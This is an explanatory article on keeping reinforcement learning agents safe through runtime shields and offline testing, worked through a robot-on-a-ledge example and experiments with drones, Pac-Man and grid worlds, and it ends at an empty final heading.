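# Runtime enforcement and offline testing for the safety of reinforcement learning agents

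## Reinforcement learning agents and two ways to check their safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Developers have applied the method to board games, autonomous driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare, but it does not guarantee that the program will behave safely.

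Two families of methods try to make up for this. Runtime enforcement checks the program's actions while it operates and corrects those that would break a safety requirement. For learning programs its best-known form is the shield, a component computed in advance that lets only safe actions through. Offline testing runs the trained program in chosen situations before anyone deploys it and looks for failures. (It has nothing to do with "offline reinforcement learning", which means learning from stored data.)

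### How an agent learns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent receives a state from the environment, selects an action, and then receives a reward and a new state. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position, the action a direction of flight, and the reward a point for arriving. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a delivery or a crash. Some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end.

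The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action. Training sets the network's weights, but it is hard to tell from the weights what the agent will do in an untested state.

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If a drone's battery level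 affects what can happen next, the state has to include it.

The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, the average over all possible episodes of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. It keeps the sum finite, and it also makes haste pay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A slower route therefore loses value even if the designer never meant to penalise slowness.

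### Why a high return does not mean safe behaviour

Maximizing expected reward can be unsafe because the average weighs each outcome by its probability, so a long series of small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently account for the safety of intermediate decisions or the risks of exploration.

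Training is itself dangerous because the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that most agents start without any description of their environment, so they learn that an action is harmful by taking it, often many times. This uses computing time in a simulation, but on a physical machine it may destroy the machine or injure someone.

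*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says that subtracting reward for unsafe actions can make an agent safer but doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent making the best decisions its knowledge allows may still choose an unsafe action. Even with better knowledge, an agent could trade safety for reward, since under any finite penalty a large enough reward will justify some risk of an accident. A more careful version, the constrained MDP, tracks costs separately from reward and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold. This stops the agent from offsetting accidents with reward, but the constraint still applies only to an average, and the article adds that it gives no safety guarantee during learning.

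Small experiments show that an agent can earn a reasonable return and still be unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a grid of slippery tiles beside lava, where it slid off course with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Some of those falls may have come from exploration rather than from the policy it had settled on.

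The drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is clearer on that point because it records the path the agent finally learned. Wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5 per cent. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. In another task from the same article, where a second drone might try to ram the first, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and received about as much reward as a shielded one. In a second task of Pranger and Könighofer's, where an adversary patrolled a fixed route and could catch the agent, the unshielded agent failed to learn to avoid it effectively, and its reward stayed low. These are toy environments, and most of the results are averages of five runs. They show that an agent can get a respectable return while behaving unsafely, but not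 how often that happens in practice.

### A robot on a ledge

Suppose a robot has to get from a state called Start to a goal. It can take a corridor, where a disturbance occasionally pushes it onto a ledge, or a shortcut that always leads over the ledge. On the ledge, it can move carefully or fast.

| State | Action | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | corridor | goal with probability 0.99, ledge with 0.01 |
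| Start | shortcut | ledge with probability 1 |
| Ledge | careful | goal with probability 0.99, fall with 0.01 |
| Ledge | fast | goal with probability 0.9, fall with 0.1 |

Reaching the goal or falling ends the episode. With a reward function added, the table is a complete MDP.

Suppose training produces a policy that takes the corridor at Start and moves fast on the ledge. The robot falls only if it is unlucky in the corridor and then unlucky on the ledge, so the probability of a fall is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one episode in a thousand.

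A competent learning algorithm could easily produce such a policy. The robot visits the ledge in one episode out of a hundred, so it gathers little experience there, and unsafe behavior there hardly lowers the average return. If careful movement takes enough extra steps, discounting gives fast movement the higher expected return, and even perfect training would select fast movement.

### Safety and liveness properties

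Whether one fall in a thousand episodes is acceptable depends on the requirements set for the robot. Computer scientists sort such requirements into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot falling. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the goal.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it has a finite beginning that nothing can repair:

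$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. Once the robot has fallen, no continuation can turn the run into one without a fall. $P$ is a liveness property if the reverse holds and every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

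The robot might still reach the goal, no matter how long it has taken. This definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including those that no real robot could carry out. Even a fall therefore does not refute "eventually reaches the goal" by itself.

Most practical requirements combine the two. "The robot reaches the goal without falling first" consists of a safety property (no fall before the goal) and a liveness property (the goal comes eventually). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a goal makes it a safety property. For example, "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because once 30 minutes have passed without an arrival, nothing can undo the failure.

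The distinction matters here because a safety violation occurs at an identifiable moment in a finite run, so a component that monitors the robot can detect it and a ten-minute test can record it. If a ten-minute test of "eventually reaches the goal" ends without an arrival, it shows only that the robot had not arrived yet. Shields also typically enforce safety properties, but these alone do not ensure that the robot reaches the goal, since a robot that never left Start would satisfy "never falls".

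A safety property also classifies each run as good or bad, while the figure of 0.001 is the probability of a bad run. Strictly, the trained policy does not satisfy "the robot never falls", because one of its possible runs ends in a fall. No policy in the ledge example is certain to satisfy this property, so a realistic requirement has to limit the probability of a violation.

### Enforcement, monitoring, testing and verification

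"Checking" an agent may mean any of four activities, which differ in when they happen and what they produce.

| Activity | When it acts | What it returns | For the ledge robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime enforcement | at each step of operation | the action to carry out, or a list of permitted ones | "careful" in place of "fast" |
| Runtime monitoring | at each step of operation | a verdict or a warning | an alarm when the robot reaches the ledge |
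| Offline testing | before deployment | recorded runs, each with a verdict | a run that ends in a fall, or a batch of runs without one |
| Formal verification | usually before deployment | a proof, or a counterexample | a proof that the model gives a fall probability of 0.001 |

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish enforcement from observation because an enforcer corrects an unsafe choice as well as detecting it, so that the agent can carry on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield placed after the agent overwrites an action if and only if the action is unsafe. To do this, the shield has to recognise danger before the harm occurs and have a better action ready.

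A runtime monitor does not change the agent's choice of action. Könighofer and colleagues observe that most monitoring methods evaluate only what has already happened, which may be too late to keep a learning agent safe. For example, a monitor that reports a robot's fall after it happens cannot help prevent it. A warning while the robot is still on the ledge is more useful, provided that a person or another component can act on it.

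Developers often use offline testing when they cannot prove a system safe and trying it in the real world is too risky. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that run the system in a simulated environment and treat it as a black box. The tester chooses the conditions and observes the behaviour, without needing to know how the system works inside. A failed test gives engineers a concrete run to replay and study. Passed tests are harder to interpret, because testing generally cannot show that a system has no failures.

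Formal verification aims at that kind of general statement by proving that a property holds for every input or state that a model covers. The multiplication that gave 0.001 was a small example, because it accounted for every possible run of the robot without running it. Verifying real agents is far harder. Könighofer and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a learning system in advance, because its behaviour is not yet known. That is right for an agent that is still learning, but a trained policy whose weights no longer change is fixed. Pranger and Könighofer mention tools that focus on verifying policies, including COOL-MC and MoGym.

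The boundaries between these activities are partly a matter of convention. Computing a shield, for example, uses techniques from formal verification. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers finding failures, estimating failure probabilities, formally analyzing which states a system can reach, and runtime monitoring, all within one mathematical framework.

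### Environment models and simulators

Enforcement and testing also differ in what they require a developer to have. An environment model is an explicit description of how the environment behaves that can be analysed mathematically, such as the table of the ledge robot's actions. A simulator is a program that can be run to see what an action leads to. If the robot is at Start and chooses the corridor, the simulator puts it at the goal or on the ledge, and the outcome may differ between runs. Anyone with a complete model can turn it into a simulator by drawing the outcomes at random. Getting a model from a simulator is much harder, because a large physics program may produce convincing motion without containing any list of states and probabilities to analyse.

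Testing needs only a simulator, which the developer often already has because the agent trained in it. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the transition probabilities are typically unknown, and reinforcement learning is a way to find a good policy without knowing them.

A shield usually needs a model of the environment, because judging an action safe requires accounting for everything that could follow it, including outcomes that no run has yet produced. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* therefore assumes that the environment behaves as an MDP and that someone has already built an abstraction of it, a simplified version that preserves what matters for safety. The abstraction can be far simpler than the environment. For example, a model meant to keep a drone from hitting buildings can leave out the temperature and the delivery address.

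Even so, Pranger and Könighofer, who built software to make shields easier to use, consider it very difficult to build a faithful model. The work takes skill in a specialised modelling language and the ability to judge which details one can drop without losing the guarantee. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) states that shielding requires a complete and accurate model, and that such a model is rarely available.

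Some researchers get around this by learning the model from the agent's own runs. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* alternates between collecting runs, learning an MDP from them and computing a shield from that MDP. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also builds its model from observed behaviour. In its experiments, the method significantly reduced the number of undesired explorations during training but did not eliminate them. A method of this kind could hardly eliminate them all, because the agent needs some experience of an unknown danger before the learned model can rule it out.

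## How a shield decides which actions to allow

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to protect circuits that are too complex to verify. The circuit itself stays unchanged, and a small component called a shield is attached to it. The shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical properties. "Synthesis" means that a program builds the shield automatically from those properties.

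Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light at once, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A controller that always showed red would satisfy all three properties but let no traffic through. They therefore required both correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the circuit and shield together satisfy the properties whatever the circuit does. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible.

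Earlier runtime enforcers halted the program at a violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until they were known to be harmless. These methods do not work for a traffic light, which must show a signal at every moment, and they would not work for a drone in flight.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* applied the idea to learning agents. Its main addition was a model of the environment. A shield for a traffic light controls the light's colour directly, so it needs little more than the list of properties. The effect of an agent's action can also depend on wind, momentum and the behaviour of other vehicles, so the shield has to account for what these might do.

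### Why a shield has to look ahead

According to Könighofer and colleagues, most runtime enforcers for ordinary software step in only once the observed run would start to violate the specification. A car driving towards a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so a shield has to keep it out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* illustrates this with a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds.

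Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. Opening it breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, which would bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also opens the valve when the water runs low, until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The limits of 93 and 4 litres came from the computation and were not written into the specification.

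### The safety game

The computation treats the agent's operation as a safety game, a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes the model allows, trying to cause a violation. The game ignores probabilities, so the environment can pick a gust that occurs once in a thousand flights as freely as calm air. The agent wins if no unsafe state ever occurs.

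To solve it, an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm builds up a set $D$ of dangerous states in rounds:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s \mid \forall a \;\; \exists s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a) : \; s' \in D_i \,\}$$

A state joins the set of dangerous states if, whichever action the agent takes there, the environment can move it into a state already in the set. In the drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one cell is so close to a building that the wind can push the drone into the building whether the drone flies north or east. The first round adds that cell. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell already in the set.

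The model has finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing and the algorithm stops. It has then reached a fixpoint, a set that another round would leave unchanged. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph. The states outside the final set $D$ form the winning region $W$, and in each of them the shield permits exactly the actions

$$\{\, a \mid \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

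The robot on the ledge shows what this method can do and where it fails. If careful movement never failed, the ledge would have one action that the environment could not exploit, so the ledge would never be added to $D$. The winning region would contain Start, the ledge and the goal, and the shield would block only fast movement on the ledge.

In the actual example, careful movement can fail too. Both actions at the ledge can therefore end in a fall, so the first round adds the ledge. The second round adds Start, because the corridor and the shortcut can both lead to the ledge. Only the goal remains in the winning region, so the shield has no action to permit at Start.

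Requirements that cover a period of time, such as the valve's three-second requirement, need one more step. A program translates the requirement into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks what has happened so far (for example, that the valve opened one second ago). Each state of the game then combines a state of the environment model with a state of the automaton. For the water tank, the game had 602 states.

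### Why the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible

When the algorithm stops, its last round has not added any state in $W$ to $D$, so each state in $W$ has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$. The shield therefore always has an action to permit. It permits only actions of this kind, so a run that starts in $W$ never leaves it and never reaches an unsafe state, because $W$ contains none. This holds for any agent, even one that is untrained, badly trained or trying to reach an unsafe state.

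To prove minimal interference, suppose the shield blocks an action. Then at least one possible outcome lies in $D$, from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, whatever the agent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* completes the proof by constructing an MDP that fits the abstraction and gives every outcome the abstraction allows a positive probability. In that MDP, the blocked action would create a chance of violation that no later correction could remove. Any shield that guarantees safety in every environment fitting the abstraction must therefore block the action too.

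The shield is minimal only relative to its model. If the model is a crude abstraction that allows outcomes that never occur in the real environment, the shield will block some harmless actions. The shield also ignores how likely an outcome is, which is why it failed on the ledge.

### Permitting a small risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) deals with environments like the ledge, where no policy is perfectly safe. Its shield keeps the probabilities in the model and blocks only actions that are too risky.

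The calculation again works backwards. Let $p_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $k$ steps that any policy can achieve. Then

$$p_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin U \text{ and } k = 0 \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The risk of a particular action, over a horizon of $h$ steps, is the average of these values over the states that may follow it:

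$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{h-1}(s')$$

The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits an action if this risk is at most a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one such action. Designers usually choose a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step can grow to near certainty.

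For the ledge robot, any horizon of two steps or more gives the same values. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield decides as follows:

| State | Action | Risk of a fall | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | careful | 0.01 | permit |
| Ledge | fast | 0.1 | block |
| Start | corridor | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | permit |
| Start | shortcut | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | permit |

The trained policy takes the corridor and moves fast on the ledge. The shield allows the corridor but replaces fast movement with careful movement, which lowers the probability of a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001.

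The shield evaluates each action from the robot's current state, so it intervened even though the policy's overall risk of 0.001 was already far below the 0.05 limit. The overall risk is low because the robot is unlikely to end up on the ledge from the corridor, but once it is there, moving fast carries a risk of 0.1.

The two risks at Start assume that the robot will move carefully if it reaches the ledge, and in this example the shield ensures that it does. In general, the risk calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action, but the shield permits any later action whose risk is below the threshold, so the risks can add up over a run.

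A stricter threshold of 0.001 would rule out the shortcut, and neither action would be allowed on the ledge. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least risky action, which is careful movement. Other designs use a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold instead. Their shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state and permits it if

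$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(s,a')$$

This shield becomes stricter as $\delta$ increases, from blocking nothing at $\delta = 0$ to allowing only the safest actions at $\delta = 1$. In contrast, a higher $\varepsilon$ makes the other shield more lenient.

In the ledge example, the two rules can give opposite answers. Under the relative rule with $\delta = 0.05$, an action may be up to 20 times as risky as the safest one. The shield permits fast movement on the ledge, which is 10 times as risky as careful movement, but blocks the shortcut, which is 100 times as risky as the corridor. The relative rule is practical because it always leaves at least one action available, but it allows large risks when every option is bad and blocks small ones when an even safer option exists.

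Once some risk is acceptable, correctness and minimal interference can conflict. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) considered shields that must keep the total probability of a violation below a limit. They proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both respect the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

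For a limit of 0.5, the example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one of the rooms dies with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that would take it in both rooms is certain to die. When the agent tries to take the deadly door in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. Blocking that door may interfere with an acceptable agent, but permitting the deadly door in both rooms lets the unacceptable agent through.

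*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the agent to state, along with each action, how it will divide a remaining "violation budget" among the possible next states. The shield then holds the agent to that division. In the coin-toss example, the agent would have to assign its whole budget to one of the two rooms before the toss. The shield also works when the designer knows only a range for each probability.

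### Acting before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. On the ledge, a pre-shield would offer the robot only careful movement, while a post-shield would let the policy output "fast" but replace it with "careful" before the robot moves.

Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that supports action masking, which means it can take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several widely used algorithms have masked versions, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and with a policy whose weights no longer change. The agent needs no information about the shield.

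Overwriting the agent's action can disturb learning. Suppose the agent chooses "fast", the shield replaces it with "careful", and the robot reaches the goal. If the algorithm credits the reward to "fast", the agent wrongly learns that "fast" led to the goal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* discusses two ways to train the agent on an action that the shield has rejected and replaced. The algorithm can penalize the rejected action. This teaches the agent to avoid it without an accident having to happen, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or the algorithm can give the rejected action the same reward as its replacement, but then the agent has no reason to avoid it. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. The same is true for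 a pre-shielded agent, which never tries the blocked actions and so never learns from experience why they are bad.

Overwriting may also slow exploration, because the agent keeps proposing actions it never gets to try. One remedy is to have the agent rank several actions and let the shield take the first safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* compared several variants on a grid of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the optimal path, while agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. A test on one small grid is not enough to establish which variant is generally best, but it shows that the choice can affect what an agent learns even when the safety guarantee is the same.

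A learning algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP, in which unsafe actions are either missing or have the effect of their replacements. For this to hold, the shield must follow the same rules throughout training, and if it has a memory, the agent must be able to observe that memory as part of the state. The algorithm converges to the best policy under the shield, which may earn less reward than the best policy without one.

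### What shields did in experiments

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested an absolute guarantee in its task with a second drone. In the shield's model, this drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held whatever the drone actually did. The agent was rewarded for delivering its package and penalized for collisions and for each step.

Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety property, and it reached its final performance in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone, so the agent only had to learn the route.

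In the task with wind, the shielded agents used probabilistic shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, the agent flew around a building and ended with a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent did. These two agents learned faster and got more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

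Jansen and colleagues tested shields on larger problems. In the arcade game Pac-Man, their shield looked ten steps ahead for collisions with ghosts. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during 300 training episodes from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest, with four ghosts, it raised the average score from about −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. The shield often prevented immediate collisions, but because it looked only ten steps ahead, it could not stop the ghosts from gradually surrounding the agent.

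The same researchers simulated a warehouse in which forklifts could collide in narrow corridors. They applied the shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more made little further difference.

A shield can make an agent safer without improving its performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a shield for the submarine game Seaquest made sure the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out and did not surface needlessly, but the agent's score was about the same as without the shield.

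In June 2026 Pranger and Könighofer published results from MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds for safety experiments that includes the slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training, with few violations. Some violations are expected because any threshold above zero permits some risk.

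In the task with the patrolling adversary, the shield accounted for the adversary's worst possible moves and used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary.

These results show what a shield can do when its model is correct. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model automatically from the program that runs the environment, so the model matches the environment by construction. A designer modeling a real warehouse has no such program to work from, and these results give little indication of how a shield would perform with a model that is only roughly correct.

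### Continuous systems

The algorithms above go through states one by one, which is impossible when positions and speeds can take infinitely many values. One solution is to group the states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with its exact position and heading as the state. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. This coarse model was so small that a program built the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

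Grouping works less well for systems with complicated motion. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute a shield with minimal interference for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Practical methods therefore work only for simpler systems or block more actions than necessary.

Control barrier functions are one such method. A designer chooses a function $b$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere, and permits an action only if the next state satisfies

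$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, b(x_t)$$

for some fixed $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ starts at zero or above, it can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. For the car approaching a cliff, $b$ could be the distance to the edge minus the distance needed to brake. The set of states with $b \ge 0$ then does the work of the winning region, without a list of states.

The method requires that a suitable action always exists, and it can be hard to find a function for which this is true. Könighofer and colleagues describe an approach by Cheng and others that uses affine barrier functions, which are linear functions of the state plus a constant. These are easy to compute but must be overly restrictive to keep the system safe. The approach also learns a more precise model of the system while it runs, so it can become less restrictive.

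Justified speculative control, developed by Fulton and Platzer, starts from a mathematical proof that a control strategy is safe as long as the environment behaves as the model describes. The strategy usually allows several actions in each situation, and a runtime monitor restricts the agent to these. If the environment departs from the model, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may then choose other actions, including unsafe ones. To reduce that danger, training can include a measure of how far the current state is from those the model covers, which guides the agent back towards them.

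## What a shield's guarantee depends on

A shield computed from a safety game provably keeps the agent from ever violating the safety property if five conditions hold. The environment model must include everything that can happen, the property must forbid everything the designer wants to prevent, and the shield must read the current state correctly. A safe action must also exist, and the shield must find it in time. Any of these conditions can fail while the shield appears to work normally.

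### A wet floor that the model leaves out

Suppose water spills on the robot's ledge, but the model covers only dry floors. Careful movement now ends in a fall with probability 0.2, and fast movement with probability 0.5. The shield still compares the dry-floor probabilities with its threshold of 0.05.

| State | Action | Risk in the model | Risk on the wet floor | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
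| Ledge | careful | 0.01 | 0.2 | permit |
| Ledge | fast | 0.1 | 0.5 | block |
| Start | corridor | 0.0001 | 0.002 | permit |
| Start | shortcut | 0.01 | 0.2 | permit |

(The risks at Start assume careful movement on the ledge.)

The trained policy takes the corridor, and the shield makes the robot move carefully if it ends up on the ledge. The robot therefore falls in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of its episodes, compared with 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 without the shield. The true fall rate with the shield is 20 times what the model predicts. The shield still helps, but only because careful movement happens to remain the safer option. If slow steps on a wet surface were riskier than quick ones, the shield would make the robot less safe.

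A policy that preferred the shortcut would do much worse, and the robot would fall in one episode out of five. The shield would be working as designed, but it permits the shortcut because the risk in the model is only 0.01.

The shield does not detect the error, because it only compares the model's risk estimates with a threshold and never checks the model against actual outcomes. A single fall would not reveal the error either, since the model predicts occasional falls. Fifty careful crossings of the ledge would reveal it, because the model predicts half a fall on average and the wet floor causes ten. But the robot reaches the ledge in only one episode in a hundred, so 50 crossings take about 5,000 episodes.

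The guarantee of a shield computed from a safety game depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. It therefore still holds on a wet floor, which changes the probabilities but adds no new outcomes. The guarantee breaks when the model omits a possible outcome, such as a gust that carries a drone two cells when the model allows only one.

### The other four conditions

A specification often describes a stand-in for the harm the designer wants to prevent. In one experiment, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* tried to prevent episodes in which a simulated racing car left the road and kept spinning. The shield's rule forbade staying off the road for several steps in a row, which tends to lead to spinning. A guarantee about the stand-in protects against the real harm only to the extent that the two occur together.

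The guarantee also depends on identifying the agent's state correctly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the robot's sensors indicate solid ground while it stands on the ledge, the shield looks up the wrong state and may permit fast movement.

Designers can include sensor errors in the model. The article recommends giving failures a probability, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail leaves the agent unable to do anything useful. When the agent can see only part of the state, computing the best policy becomes very hard or even impossible in general. A shield can then permit only some of the safe actions. Researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples.

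If no safe action exists, no shield can enforce the original requirement, and the practical solution is to lower the requirement. A probabilistic shield can also run out of permitted actions partway through a run. On the wet ledge, a shield with a correct model would permit neither action, because both exceed its risk threshold of 0.05. Allowing the safer one would be sensible, but it would still carry a risk of 0.2, so the threshold would no longer limit the robot's risk.

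Finally, the shield must determine which actions are safe before the agent has to act. Most designs do the heavy computing in advance and store the results in a table. For a classic Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to 10<sup>12</sup>. Even then, the shield for their largest maze took about six hours to compute on a single processor core. Könighofer and colleagues instead analyse the coming actions between decisions. This avoids the long preparation but works only if the analysis finishes before the next decision is due.

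### Small risks add up

A probabilistic shield usually limits the risk of each action, while the designer may care about the risk of the whole run. Suppose an agent makes ten independent decisions and each time takes an action with a risk of 0.05, which a threshold of 0.05 permits. The probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Every decision was within the limit, and the agent still fails in two runs out of five.

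*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a thought experiment to show why a stricter rule is not an easy remedy. An agent repeatedly chooses between a cautious action A and a risky action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes B at most once. The agent has made one choice and now wants to take B. The designer has three options:

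- **Permit B.** If the agent takes only A afterwards, the limit can still hold. But the shield will reason in the same way at every step, so an agent could take B each time and break the limit.
- **Permit B only if the agent has not taken it before.** This respects the limit, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict an agent because of an earlier risk that it has already survived.
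- **Never permit B.** This works in the example. In other environments, it can block every action even though a safe policy exists.

The article permits B, as does the threshold shield for the ledge robot. A good argument for this is that once a danger has passed, it has no bearing on what can happen next. But if an operator has promised that at most one flight in ten will crash, the risks that turned out well count too, because the promise covers all flights, and some of the others that took the same risk will have crashed.

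Jansen and colleagues considered a version of the strictest option, which assumes that the agent will make the worst possible choices after the current one. This would set a real limit on the risk, but they warned that it could restrict the agent too much or leave it with no permitted action.

Heck and colleagues developed shields that track risk over a run and assume how the agent would have acted in other runs. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those other runs and allows only the safest actions once the agent has reached its risk limit. It offers only a limited safety guarantee, and in experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour in other runs and guarantees that the agent stays within the risk limit, but in practice it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

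They then built intermediate shields step by step from records of past runs, permitting an additional action only where the total risk stays within the limit. These shields keep the full guarantee and allow much more than the pessimistic shield. Their main weakness is that a permissive one may need a very large set of records. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limits the total risk.

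### Dangers beyond the horizon

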